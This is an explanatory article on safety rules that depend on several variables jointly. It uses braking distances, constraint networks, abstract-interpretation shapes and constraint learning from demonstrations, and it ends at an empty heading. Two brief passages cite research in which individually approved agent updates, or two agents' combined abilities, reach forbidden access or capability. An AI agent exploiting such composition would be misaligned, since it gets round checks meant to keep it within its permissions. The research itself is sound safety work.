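# Joint safety conditions missed by learning each constraint separately

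## What a joint safety condition is

A joint safety condition is a safety rule that depends on the values of two or more variables together, so nobody can check it one variable at a time. Such conditions occur in driving, software, drug manufacture and AI agents. They are easy to overlook because engineers and many learning algorithms work one variable at a time, and each variable can pass its own check while the combination is dangerous.

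A car approaching a stationary obstacle is about the simplest case. Suppose the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, the car travels v metres during that second and another v²/16 metres while braking, so the gap to the obstacle must be at least

v + v²/16 metres.

At 10 m/s the car needs about 16 m to stop, so a gap of 20 m is enough. At 30 m/s it needs about 86 m, so a gap of 100 m is enough. But at 30 m/s with a gap of 20 m, the car hits the obstacle two-thirds of a second after the driver notices it, before the brakes come on.

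Now give the two safe approaches to a learning algorithm that records only the range of safe speeds and the range of safe gaps. It records speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and gaps from 20 to 100 m. Both ranges are accurate, since every speed and every gap in them is safe in some situation. Used together as a test of safety, they let the crash through:

| Speed | Gap | Distance needed | Result | Inside both ranges? |
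|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 16 m | stops | yes |
| 10 m/s | 100 m | 16 m | stops | yes |
| 30 m/s | 100 m | 86 m | stops | yes |
| 30 m/s | 20 m | 86 m | crashes | yes |

The formula is a special case of a result by three researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They proved that a car following another in the same direction needs a gap of

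vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/2b − u²/2B

(or zero, if this is negative). Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. Setting u and a to zero, ρ to one second and b to 8 m/s² gives v + v²/16.

These settings are somewhat optimistic. They roughly match the official British stopping distances, which Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* lists as 23 m at 30 mph and 96 m at 70 mph; the formula gives 25 m and 93 m. But the official figures assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, according to *Stopping distances*, a page by the road safety charity Brake. When Brake asked the transport research group TRL to review the evidence, TRL put the average at 1.5 seconds. The Texas Department of Transportation's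 *Stopping Sight Distance* is more cautious still, using 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2 ft/s² (about 3.4 m/s²). On those assumptions a car at 30 m/s needs about 207 m, and the "safe" approach with a 100 m gap also ends in a crash. The exact line between safe and unsafe is therefore debatable, but under all these assumptions the gap a car needs grows with its speed.

### The terms

A *variable* is anything that can differ between situations, such as speed, gap or an oven's power setting. A *constraint* is a rule that divides situations into allowed and forbidden ones. A *separate constraint* limits one variable regardless of the others' values.

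Traffic rules contain both separate constraints and joint conditions. In The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, rule 124 sets maximum speeds, which are separate constraints. Under rule 125, the speed limit is only a maximum, and driving at it may still be unsafe in the current conditions. Under rule 126, a driver should never get closer to the vehicle in front than the overall stopping distance. This is a joint condition because the stopping distance depends on speed. The regulation on automated lane keeping, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, also contains a joint condition, since it sets the minimum following distance as the car's present speed multiplied by a minimum time gap.

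The *projection* of the safe situations onto a variable is the set of values that variable takes across all of them. If you plot every safe situation on a chart, with speed along the bottom and gap up the side, the projection onto speed is the shadow that the safe region casts on the bottom axis. The algorithm above estimated two projections and combined them into a *box*, which contains every combination that keeps each variable within its own lower and upper limits. With two variables, a box is a rectangle. Projection discards the information about which speed went with which gap, and combining the ranges afterwards can't recover it. A large share of a box learned this way may be unsafe.

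Anyone who relies on such a box makes the *factorization assumption* that separate constraints, or constraints on small groups of variables, fully describe the set of safe situations. People often make this assumption without intending to. It can enter through the *hypothesis class*, the set of rules that a learning method can output. If the method can only output boxes, its designer has assumed that safety factorizes, regardless of the data.

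The *interaction order* of a failure is the number of conditions that must hold together to cause it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) call this the failure-triggering fault interaction number in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They describe a hypothetical microwave oven whose control module fails when the power is on "High" and the time is set to 20 minutes. The failure has order two because it doesn't occur at high power for a shorter time or at lower power for 20 minutes. Slides on the NASA website give examples from inside a program. A failure of order one might occur whenever pressure is below 10. A failure of order two might need pressure below 10 and volume above 300, because the faulty line is in a nested branch that runs only when both conditions hold.

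Orders above two also occur, and they are the reason why the factorization assumption covers "small groups of variables" as well as single ones. Return to the car, and suppose that rain halves its braking to 4 m/s². At 15 m/s it now needs about 43 m to stop, where on a dry road it needed 29 m. Consider a speed of 15 m/s, a gap of 35 m and a wet road. Each pair of these is acceptable in some situation:

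- 15 m/s with a 35 m gap is safe on a dry road.
- 15 m/s on a wet road is safe with a 50 m gap.
- A 35 m gap on a wet road is safe at 10 m/s.

All three together are a crash. Somebody who had carefully checked every pair would still have approved it.

The variables need not be physical quantities. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about an AI agent that keeps its instructions and memory from one task to the next. One update to the instructions adds Bob to an authorised group, whose members may use stored accounts. Another update stores a bank account in the memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the account, because he needs to be in the group and the account needs to be stored. The two together do give him access, although neither looked wrong to whoever approved it.

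### Three ways to miss a joint condition

A learner or a tester can miss a joint condition for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

The rule language may be unable to state the condition. A box limits speed and gap separately, so any box that contains the safe approaches at 10 m/s with a 20 m gap and at 30 m/s with a 100 m gap must also contain the crash at 30 m/s with a 20 m gap. More data cannot fix this. Even if the data included the crash, labelled as a crash, the algorithm could exclude it only by also excluding one of the safe approaches. The remedy is a larger hypothesis class. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses one for highway driving, in the form of a neural network that assigns a single constraint value to each combination of speed and gap.

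The data may never show the bad combination, because many methods learn from *demonstrations*, recorded examples of an expert doing a task safely. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) monitored the simulated experts in their driving and robotics benchmark, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and normally left out any run that broke a rule. An algorithm then has to infer what is forbidden from what is missing, which is ambiguous. If no driver in the data came within 20 m of an obstacle at 30 m/s, the reason may be that it would have been reckless, or that the road was empty that day.

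*Inverse constraint learning* reduces the ambiguity by assuming that the expert's goal is known. If the expert passes up an option that would have served the goal better, some rule probably forbids it. This helps only where the goal gave the expert a reason to go. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, analysed which parts of a constraint an algorithm can recover and found that this depends partly on the available demonstrations. A flexible hypothesis class does not remove the remaining ambiguity, because if the slow drivers in the data stay close and the fast ones keep their distance, both a box and a curve fit the data perfectly.

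Finally, testing may never cover the combination. Kuhn and colleagues describe a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. It has 10²⁰ possible settings, and most budgets allow a few hundred tests. A tester can try every value of every input in ten tests by setting all the inputs to their first value, then all to their second, and so on. This looks thorough, but it covers only 1,900 of the 19,000 possible pairs of values. Likewise, a tester who runs the microwave on High for one minute and on Low for twenty has tried both of the values that are dangerous together and seen nothing wrong.

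The benchmark of Liu and colleagues has this gap in its scoring. Its two highway rules are a speed of at most 40 m/s and a distance of at least 20 m to other cars. Even in the version where both rules apply, the researchers report violations of each limit separately. A car doing 40 m/s just 20 m behind another one therefore breaks neither limit. Under the braking formula, it would need 140 m to stop for a stationary obstacle, and a 40 m gap even if the car in front were moving at the same speed and both could brake equally hard. The algorithms in the benchmark use neural networks, which can represent a joint condition, but the violation rates don't measure whether they have learned one. Two years later, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still used the same task, with the speed limit and the distance limit in two separate environments.

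Evidence about one of these problems is often weak evidence about the others. Mathematical results mainly concern the rule language. Experiments on learning from demonstrations concern both the rule language and the data, and it can be hard to tell which caused a failure. Records of software faults bear on testing because they show how many conditions testers need to combine. Most experiments on AI models and agents also bear on testing because they show what happens when someone first tests the parts together.

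### Why people work variable by variable anyway

The main attraction of learning each constraint separately is that it takes far fewer examples. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the number of combinations of any t of n variables, with v values each, is vᵗ multiplied by the number of ways to choose t variables from n. The device with 20 inputs, at 10 values each, has 200 single values, 19,000 pairs and 1.14 million triples. One test can cover many combinations at once, which eases the problem, but the growth is still steep. A box for the same device needs only 40 numbers, two for each input.

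Separate limits are also easier to read and follow. In the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on drug development, a "proven acceptable range" is a range for one process setting, found while the other settings stay constant. The guidance states that a combination of such ranges "does not constitute a design space", its term for the combinations of inputs and settings that a manufacturer has shown to assure quality. It still allows manufacturers to use a box, provided the box lies inside the design space. In its worked example, two settings jointly determine how well a tablet dissolves. When the first setting is 46, the second can go up to 1.5. A manufacturer may instead keep the first between 44 and 53 and the second between 0 and 1.1 at all times, and might prefer this for "operational simplicity".

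That box is safe but less flexible. PharmTech's *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)* notes that separate ranges exclude some workable settings in most cases. The car also has a safe box, with a maximum speed of 10 m/s and a minimum gap of 17 m, but these limits rule out motorway driving. So separate constraints are not dangerous in themselves. The problem in the braking example was that the box was drawn around the safe examples instead of inside the safe region. Drawing it inside the region requires knowing roughly where the joint boundary lies.

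Separate limits also make it easier to divide responsibility. A driver can obey a speed limit, and the police can enforce it, without anyone measuring the gap. Factories and software teams divide their work similarly, with each group responsible for its own part. Sometimes this division is provably sound. The braking rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is joint in speed and gap, but it treats each neighbouring car separately. The car calculates the maximum acceleration each neighbour permits and uses the smallest, which satisfies all the limits at once. The researchers had to choose their definitions carefully to make this work. If a car also had a duty to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which would take much more computation.

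Without a proof of that kind, approving each part does not guarantee that the whole is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this for AI agents with a deliberately small counterexample, in which two agents can reach a forbidden capability by combining their abilities, though neither can reach it alone.

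## What separate constraints can and cannot express

Separate constraints can express a safety rule exactly if and only if swapping the value of any one variable between any two safe situations always produces two more safe situations. The braking rule fails this test because swapping the gaps of the two safe approaches produces the crash.

### Why the test works

Let S be the set of safe situations, and let P₁ to Pₙ be its projections onto the n variables. The *product* of the projections is the set of all combinations that take each variable's value from its own projection. S always lies inside the product, because every value in a safe situation belongs to the corresponding projection. Separate constraints can express a nonempty S if and only if S equals the product.

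If S equals the product, requiring each variable i to lie in Pᵢ expresses it. Conversely, suppose some separate constraints allow exactly S, and let Aᵢ be the set of values that the constraint on variable i allows. Every combination of values from these sets is then safe, and no other combination is, so Aᵢ contains exactly the values that variable i takes in safe situations. Therefore Aᵢ equals Pᵢ, and S is the product.

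When the safe set S is smaller than the product of its projections, separate constraints that permit everything in S must each permit the whole of the corresponding projection. Together they then permit the whole product, including the unsafe combinations outside S. They can exclude those combinations only by also forbidding something safe.

The swap test follows. If S is a product, swapping values between safe situations always gives a safe situation. Conversely, suppose all swaps are safe, and take any combination p₁, …, pₙ from the product. Start with a safe situation that contains p₁, then swap in p₂ from a safe situation that contains it, then p₃, and so on. Each swap gives a safe situation, and the last gives p₁, …, pₙ, so that combination is safe.

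Database theory has the same result, since a safe set is a table with a column for each variable and a row for each safe situation. In *Multivalued Dependencies and a New Normal Form for Relational Databases*, Fagin (1977) gave the condition under which a table is the product of two of its projections. He described the two groups of columns in such a table as "orthogonal", meaning that a value in one does not restrict the other.

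The projections alone don't show whether this condition holds. Suppose two switches are safe in all four combinations of up and down, and two others are safe only when both are up or both are down. In both cases each switch can safely be up or down, so the projections are identical.

### How much of the braking box is unsafe

Suppose the safe approaches in a data set span speeds of 5 to 30 m/s and gaps of 20 to 150 m. The learned box is 25 wide and 130 high, so its area is 3,250. The gap a car needs, v + v²/16, reaches 20 m at a speed of √384 − 8, or about 11.6 m/s. Below that speed, every gap in the box is long enough. Above it, the gaps between 20 m and the curve lead to a crash, and their area is

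∫ (v + v²/16 − 20) dv, from v = 11.6 to v = 30

= [v²/2 + v³/48 − 20v], from 11.6 to 30

≈ 412.5 + 132.2 ≈ 545.

The 545 dangerous combinations make up 17% of the box. More safe examples cannot remove any of them, because the learner draws the smallest box that contains its examples. A new safe example either falls inside the box and changes nothing or falls outside and makes the box larger, so any dangerous combination already in the box stays there.

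The 17% is a share of the box's area, not the probability of a crash, because real drivers aren't spread evenly over the box. It also depends on parts of the data unrelated to the danger. If the longest gap had been 100 m instead of 150 m, the unsafe area would still be 545, but the box would shrink to 2,000 and the share would rise to 27%. Adding examples from long empty roads therefore makes the box look safer by this measure, even though the unsafe area stays the same size.

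### Checking pairs and larger groups

The obvious fix is to check variables in pairs. Montanari (1974) analyzed what this can achieve in *Networks of Constraints*. His application was picture recognition, where finding an ear limits where the mouth can be. He estimated that practical problems have about 20 variables with 1,000 values each. A complete record of the possible combinations would then take 10⁶⁰ bits, while tables for every pair of variables would take about 400 million bits in total.

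Montanari's method projects the allowed set onto each pair of variables, then accepts any combination whose pairs all occur in those projections. He proved that this accepts every allowed combination, and that no tighter collection of pairwise checks does so. In an example from his paper, three variables can each be 1 or 2, and only (1,1,1), (1,2,2) and (2,2,1) are allowed. Pairwise checks that accept these three also accept (1,2,1), because its first two values occur together in (1,2,2), its first and last in (1,1,1), and its last two in (2,2,1). Banning any of those pairs to exclude (1,2,1) would also exclude an allowed combination.

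The same reasoning applies to checks on k variables at a time. As k rises from 1 to n, the accepted set shrinks or stays the same, starting as the product of the single-variable projections and ending as the safe set itself. It can stay the same until k reaches n.

A heater could be wired to three switches like a stairwell light, so that flipping any switch turns it on or off. Suppose the heater is safe only when it is off, which happens when an even number of switches are up. With 1 for up and 0 for down, the safe combinations are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two switches take all four positions, 00, 01, 10 and 11, among these safe combinations, so no pairwise check forbids anything. The checks therefore pass all eight combinations, including the four that leave the heater on. With ten switches, a check on any nine of them still passes everything, even though half of the 1,024 combinations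 are unsafe.

Dechter's textbook chapter *Constraint Networks* uses a counting argument to show that pairwise checks can't express most possible rules. With n variables of k values each, there are 2 to the power kⁿ possible rules, but at most about 2 to the power k²n² collections of pairwise checks. For ten on/off settings, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ rules and 2⁴⁰⁰ collections, so pairwise checks can express only a tiny fraction of the rules. The argument is limited evidence about real safety rules, because engineers don't choose them at random, and most of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules are arbitrary lists with no physical meaning. Failure records are needed to find out how many variables real failures involve.

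Database designers meet the same problem when they split a wide table into narrower ones. They call a split *lossless* if joining the narrow tables gives back the original. Maier's textbook chapter *Multivalued Dependencies, Join Dependencies and Further Normal Forms* gives the example of an airline timetable in which flight 106 uses a 747 on Mondays and either a 747 or a 1011 on Thursdays. If the timetable is split into one table of flights and days and another of flights and aircraft, joining them wrongly lists a 1011 for the Monday flight. The chapter also has a table that can be recovered by joining all three of its pairwise projections but not by joining any two, so leaving out one pair can matter even when the pairs together are sufficient.

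A table that isn't a product can sometimes still be split without loss. Fagin proved that a table can be split this way into two narrower tables that share a column if and only if the swap test holds among rows with the same value in that column. The braking rule for a car with an obstacle ahead in each of two neighbouring lanes it might use meets this condition, because at any given speed, the gap the car needs to one obstacle doesn't depend on the gap to the other. The rule can therefore be split without loss into two rules, each about speed and one gap.

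Checking in advance whether a split is lossless can be easy or very hard. *The Theory of Joins in Relational Databases* gives efficient algorithms for cases where every known dependency is a functional one, meaning that some columns determine the value of another. A safety tester rarely has a list of such dependencies. According to *Constraint Networks*, deciding whether pairwise checks can represent an arbitrary relation is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely.

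### Choosing different variables

All of this assumes a fixed set of variables, and a different choice can turn a joint condition into a separate constraint. If the car's margin is defined as its gap minus (v + v²/16), the braking rule requires only that the margin not be negative. Adding a variable can also help. In Montanari's example, pairwise checks become sufficient with a fourth variable that takes a different value in each of the three allowed combinations.

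*Constraint Networks* describes a general version of the technique, which turns each constraint into a variable whose values are the combinations that constraint allows. Any set of constraints then becomes a set of pairwise ones. But defining the new variable requires knowing the joint rule, so this is most useful to engineers who already have the formula. A learner that receives only speeds and gaps would have to discover the margin itself.

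### Shapes between a box and the exact rule

Other shapes capture only some of the relations between variables. Many come from *abstract interpretation*, a way of analysing a program without running it on every input. The analyser calculates a region guaranteed to contain every combination of values the program's variables can take. If the region contains no errors, neither does the program. Making the region too large is safe, because the extra combinations only cause false alarms. But when a region is drawn around safe examples and used to grant permission, extra combinations can cause accidents.

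The simplest of these regions is a box, which can be a poor approximation. In an example from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), x and y are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. Their possible combinations form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around them is the whole square. Such errors can build up in a calculation. Adding a number between 0 and 1 to its own negative always gives 0, but an analyser that tracks only ranges computes a range of −1 to 1.

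Miné's *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices* develops a method for *zones*, which add limits on the difference between two variables. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* extends it to limits on sums as well. Both kinds of shape can express more than boxes but less than *polyhedra*, which can limit any weighted sum of any number of variables. The last column of this table shows how much of the braking example's unsafe area remains when each shape fits the safe situations as tightly as it can.

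| Shape | Form of inequality | Cost with n variables | Unsafe area admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval (box) | a ≤ x ≤ b | memory and time grow as n | 545 |
| Zone | also x − y ≤ c | memory grows as n², time as n³ | 375 |
| Octagon | ±x ± y ≤ c | memory grows as n², time as n³ | 375 |
| Polyhedron | a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c | memory exponential in practice | 0 |

The zone improves on the box by requiring the gap in metres to exceed the speed in m/s by at least 8.4. This is the tightest limit of its form, and it cuts a triangle of area 169 off the box. The octagon also limits speed plus gap, but these extra inequalities exclude nothing more, because the slowest car at the shortest gap and the fastest car at the longest gap are both safe.

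The zone's result depends heavily on the units, even when the cars' behavior is the same. Zones can limit the difference between two variables but not a weighted difference, so their sloping edges always have the same slope. With speed in km/h, that slope happens to fit the braking curve much better, and the unsafe area falls from 375 to 29 (converted back to the original units).

Polyhedra can have edges of any slope. The required gap here rises more and more steeply with speed, which makes the safe region *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two safe situations stays inside it. The smallest polyhedron around any set of safe examples therefore also stays inside the safe region and contains no crashes. Many safe regions aren't convex. For example, a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a path halfway between those two would hit it.

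Zheng and Yao (2026), in *Analyzing the Analyzers*, counted the extra combinations. In one example, x and y are positive whole numbers whose product is at most 6, which allows 14 combinations. The tightest box runs from 1 to 6 in both directions and admits 22 extra combinations. The octagon admits 13 of these, partly because the example uses 3-bit numbers, which wrap round when a sum gets too large. In ordinary arithmetic, even the best polyhedron, a triangle with corners at (1,1), (1,6) and (6,1), admits seven extra combinations, including (3,4).

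In a test on 2,006 formulas generated from C programs, the tightest possible boxes had an average precision of 76.1% and the tightest possible octagons 77.2%, but octagons took about ten times as long. Limits on sums added almost no precision. The best result, 85.7%, came from tracking each binary digit of each number separately, which still uses only separate constraints but applies them to the digits instead of the whole numbers.

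So a more expressive shape is not necessarily much better. However, the averages come from program analysis, and the team had to drop about a third of its original formulas because the counting took too long. The averages don't predict the gain for any particular safety rule. In the braking example, a single well-chosen sloping edge removes about 95% of the unsafe area.

Octagon algorithms have also become faster. Adding an inequality to an octagon requires working out everything that follows from it together with the existing ones. The original method takes time that grows as n³, and *Incrementally Closing Octagons* (2016) presents methods whose time grows as n². Albarghouthi describes the same compromise for polyhedra in neural network verification, where more faces give a closer fit but slow the calculation.

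### What a richer rule costs in data

A richer hypothesis class can state more rules, so it takes more examples to eliminate the wrong ones. A standard argument shows how many are enough. Suppose the class contains the true rule, and the learner picks any rule that agrees with m random examples, each labelled safe or unsafe. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If the class contains H rules, the chance that any such bad rule survives is at most H·e^(−εm). This falls to δ or less once

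m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A learner might need to find a rule for 20 on/off settings that is wrong in at most 1% of cases, with 95% confidence. If each setting has a separate constraint, which can leave it free, fix it on or fix it off, there are 3²⁰ possible rules, and about 2,500 examples are enough. For pairwise checks, there are 190 pairs of settings with four combinations each, so there are at most 2⁷⁶⁰ collections of checks, and about 53,000 examples are enough. If the learner may use any rule, the same formula gives about 73 million examples, and it would be quicker to try all 1,048,576 combinations of settings. These example counts are upper bounds, and a good learner may need fewer.

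Practical tools also need more data as the number of terms grows. *Counterexample-Guided Approach to Finding Numerical Invariants* (Nguyen, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that finds equations relating a program's variables. It sets up an equation with an unknown coefficient for every possible term, then solves for the coefficients using values recorded from runs of the program. An equation with n terms needs at least n different sets of values. Allowing powers and products up to the second degree gives 10 terms for three variables and 231 for 20. With too few runs, the tool finds equations that hold only by coincidence, so it searches for inputs that violate them and uses those inputs to collect more values.

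A learner that has only examples of safe behaviour can never eliminate a rule that allows everything, because that rule agrees with every example. The formula above therefore doesn't apply. The usual solution is to choose the tightest rule in the class that allows all the examples. The tightest box still allows crashes, while in a class that can list individual combinations, the tightest rule allows only the exact situations in the data, so it is useless for new ones.

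The real boundary lies somewhere between these extremes. Safe examples alone don't show where, but extra knowledge can help. For a stationary obstacle, we can assume that going slower or leaving more room never makes a safe approach unsafe. Any approach at least as slow as a safe example, with at least as much room, is then also safe. The earlier examples therefore cover speeds up to 10 m/s with at least 20 m of room, and speeds up to 30 m/s with at least 100 m. The resulting rule still excludes the crash at 30 m/s and 20 m. It is joint, sound and learned entirely from safe examples, but its soundness depends on the assumption, which would fail on a motorway with traffic behind, where a car can be dangerously slow.

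### A smaller box inside the safe region

A box that lies entirely inside the safe region is sound but forbids some safe driving, as the limits of 10 m/s and 17 m did. For the braking rule, soundness is easy to check, because the fastest speed and the shortest gap in the box are the worst case. If the car can stop from that corner, it can stop from anywhere in the box. Within the range of the earlier data, the safe area is 3,250 − 545, or 2,705. Three sound boxes keep these shares of it:

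| Maximum speed | Minimum gap | Safe area kept | Safe driving it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 m/s | 20 m | 31% | anything faster than about 41 km/h |
| 25 m/s | 65 m | 63% | close following in slow traffic, and the fastest motorway driving |
| 30 m/s | 87 m | 58% | any gap under 87 m, even at walking pace |

The middle box is close to the largest possible, but it would be a poor choice in town, where a car at 10 m/s needs only 16 m but would have to leave 65 m. The best box depends on which safe situations people need.

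Using several boxes recovers much of the loss. Suppose the minimum gap is 20 m at speeds up to 10 m/s, 45 m up to 20 m/s, and 87 m up to 30 m/s. These limits keep 86% of the safe area and allow no crashes. The gap limit now depends on the speed band, so it is a joint condition again, though a simple one.

For some rules, a sound box is almost useless. In the heater example, flipping any one switch from a safe combination turns the heater on. Separate rules must therefore fix the position of every switch, so the largest sound box contains only one of the four safe combinations.

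The loss can also grow quickly with the number of variables. Suppose n machines share a power supply, and the safe rule is that their total draw must not exceed its capacity. The largest sound box limits each machine to 1/n of the capacity. This box contains n!/nⁿ of the safe region, which is 50% for two machines, 22% for three and 0.04% for ten. The separate limits are simple and don't require measuring the total draw, but with ten machines, none may use more than a tenth of the capacity, even when the other nine are off. A fuse on the shared supply avoids this waste because it responds to the total current, which is what the joint condition limits.

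## Experiments on learning constraints from demonstrations

Several algorithms that learn constraints from demonstrations can represent joint conditions, but researchers have mostly tested them on limits on a single quantity. The main exceptions are tests with obstacles, where the constraint depends on both coordinates of a position together, and a 2025 experiment in which the learned constraint also depended on which way a car was facing.

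### Inferring a rule from what the expert avoids

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that much of the later work builds on. Their learner has a model of the world made of *states*, such as the squares of a grid, and *actions*, such as moves between squares. It also knows the expert's goal, in the form of a numerical reward. An expert with no hidden rule to obey should prefer better routes without always taking the best one. The method assumes that a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

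P(ξ) = e^(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(R) over all possible routes.

A constraint makes some routes impossible, which removes their terms from Z and makes every remaining route more probable. If a constraint forbids something the expert did, the demonstrations have probability zero, and the learner rejects that constraint. The best of the other constraints is the one that removes the most probability from Z, because it forbids what an unconstrained expert would most likely have done.

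Suppose a robot can reach its goal by three routes, of lengths 2, 3 and 4, and its reward is minus the length. An unconstrained expert would take them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, but in ten demonstrations the expert takes the middle route every time. Blocking the short route raises the probability of taking the middle one from 24% to 73%, which makes the ten demonstrations about 57,000 times as likely. Blocking the long route makes them only 2.6 times as likely. The learner therefore has strong evidence that something blocks the short route and almost none that something blocks the long one.

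The method works only if the learner chooses from a limited list of constraints. Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as any set of state-action pairs, but a learner that could pick any such set would always forbid everything the expert hadn't done. Their algorithm therefore uses a short list of candidates, each forbidding one state, one action or one *feature* (a property that the designer defines). It repeatedly adds the candidate that removes the most probability, recalculating each time, and stops when another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

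Choosing constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but after i rounds the chosen constraints remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints would remove. This guaranteed minimum is 75% after two rounds and 70% after three, and it never falls below 63%.

In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an expert heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a stopping rule that allowed weak candidates, the predicted routes matched the data closely, but many of the learned constraints were false.

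The pair then divided a floor into one-foot squares and applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. The algorithm had used walks without the obstacle to learn how people normally cross the space. It detected the obstacle but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly banned three others.

### Where factorization enters

Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a given road, the law may limit a particular car to 100 km/h, and its engine may limit it to 4 m/s². The learner can express these limits by forbidding every state above 100 km/h and every action above 4 m/s². Its compound constraints are unions of such bans, so every permitted action remains allowed in every permitted state, and the allowed speeds and accelerations in this example form a box.

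Now suppose the car skids if it accelerates at more than 3 m/s² while travelling faster than 80 km/h. The demonstrations include gentle acceleration at 90 km/h and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s² at 30 km/h. The learner can't forbid 90 km/h or 3.5 m/s², because each appears in a demonstration. It can exclude the skid only if the designer supplies a feature that is present when speed and acceleration are both high.

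This separation is between the state and the action, and a single state can include several variables. If each state specifies both a speed and a gap, 30 m/s with a 20 m gap is one state, and the learner can forbid it without forbidding that speed or that gap in other states. The obstacle on the floor was a joint condition of this kind. A person can stand in any row of squares and in any column, but not where the obstacle's rows and columns cross.

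However, each ban covers only one state. In the braking example, with states 1 m/s wide and 1 m long, covering the unsafe area of 545 takes roughly 545 separate bans, and the learner needs evidence for each.

Some joint rules about states and actions also follow from simpler bans. In a world without chance events, the algorithm forbids any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and it repeats this step until nothing changes. For example, if 101 km/h is forbidden, speeding up at 100 km/h is forbidden too, but the car may still drive at 100 km/h and speed up from lower speeds. The skid rule follows in this way only if the model includes skidding as a state that the learner can forbid.

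### How much the demonstrations settle

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay counted how many rules could explain the same data. They used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Each square can be safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe regions.

A demonstration shows that every square on its route is safe. The expert wanted the shortest safe route, so any shorter route must cross at least one unsafe square. The table shows how many regions remain possible as demonstrations accumulate.

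| Demonstrations | Regions left, using the demonstrations alone | Regions left, using the shorter routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the expert has visited 17 of the 25 squares, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possibilities for the other eight. The shorter routes rule out all but three of these, which differ only in whether one, the other or both of two squares are unsafe. No demonstration can show which, because no task has a shorter route that passes through only one of them.

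The three researchers also proved a general limit. If a system moves at most a distance Δx in each time step, a learner can identify with certainty only unsafe states within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. A shortcut that goes deeper also crosses unsafe states nearer the edge, and any of these could explain why the expert avoided it. If time is continuous, the learner can identify with certainty only the edge itself. To infer anything about the interior, it has to assume something about the region's shape.

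### Assuming a shape

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, made such an assumption. In their most general version, the unsafe region is a union of boxes. Unlike a box drawn around the safe examples, a forbidden box can exclude a combination of values without excluding each value separately. For example, a forbidden box covering speeds above 25 m/s with gaps below 60 m still allows high speeds with longer gaps, and short gaps at lower speeds. With enough boxes, a learner can approximate almost any joint condition.

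Their program searches for boxes that contain no point on any demonstration and at least one point on every route with a lower objective value than the demonstrated one. It certifies a new situation as safe if no arrangement of boxes that fits the data would include that situation.

The certificate is provably correct if the program uses at least as many boxes as the true unsafe region needs. The true region is then one of the arrangements the program considers, so it can't certify anything inside that region as safe. The proof fails with too few boxes. For example, if there are two separate dangers and the demonstrations go near only one of them, a single box can explain all the data, and the program may then certify the other danger as safe.

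No amount of data can rule this out, because the demonstrations may never have approached some dangers. An engineer who knows an upper limit on the number of boxes can restore the guarantee by using that many boxes, but the program may then certify much less.

Chou and colleagues tested joint conditions in two dimensions. One was a U-shaped region made of three boxes, with six demonstrations. After two demonstrations, the program used two boxes and wrongly marked some safe space as unsafe. This error disappeared when it switched to three boxes. Another was a diagonal "I", which no finite number of boxes can match exactly. The program needed three boxes to explain one demonstration and six to explain four. A neural network trained on the same data was about as accurate. The braking rule would also be hard to match with boxes, because its edge is a curve.

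The researchers chose these demonstrations to be informative. When they repeated the U-shaped test with random demonstrations, the program still learned the region but needed more of them.

The high-dimensional tests used simpler rules. A robot arm with seven joints had to keep its hand within limits on three position coordinates and three angles, a rule that takes only 12 numbers to specify. A simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables had to respect limits on three rates of rotation. In both cases the safe region is a box, so separate constraints describe it perfectly.

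The program recovered the arm's limits almost exactly from seven computer-generated demonstrations, and the quadrotor's exactly from two. The neural network was less accurate in both tests. These results show that knowing the right shape saves a lot of data. The only joint conditions in the tests had two variables, so the tests don't measure how well the method learns a joint condition among many.

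### Neural networks

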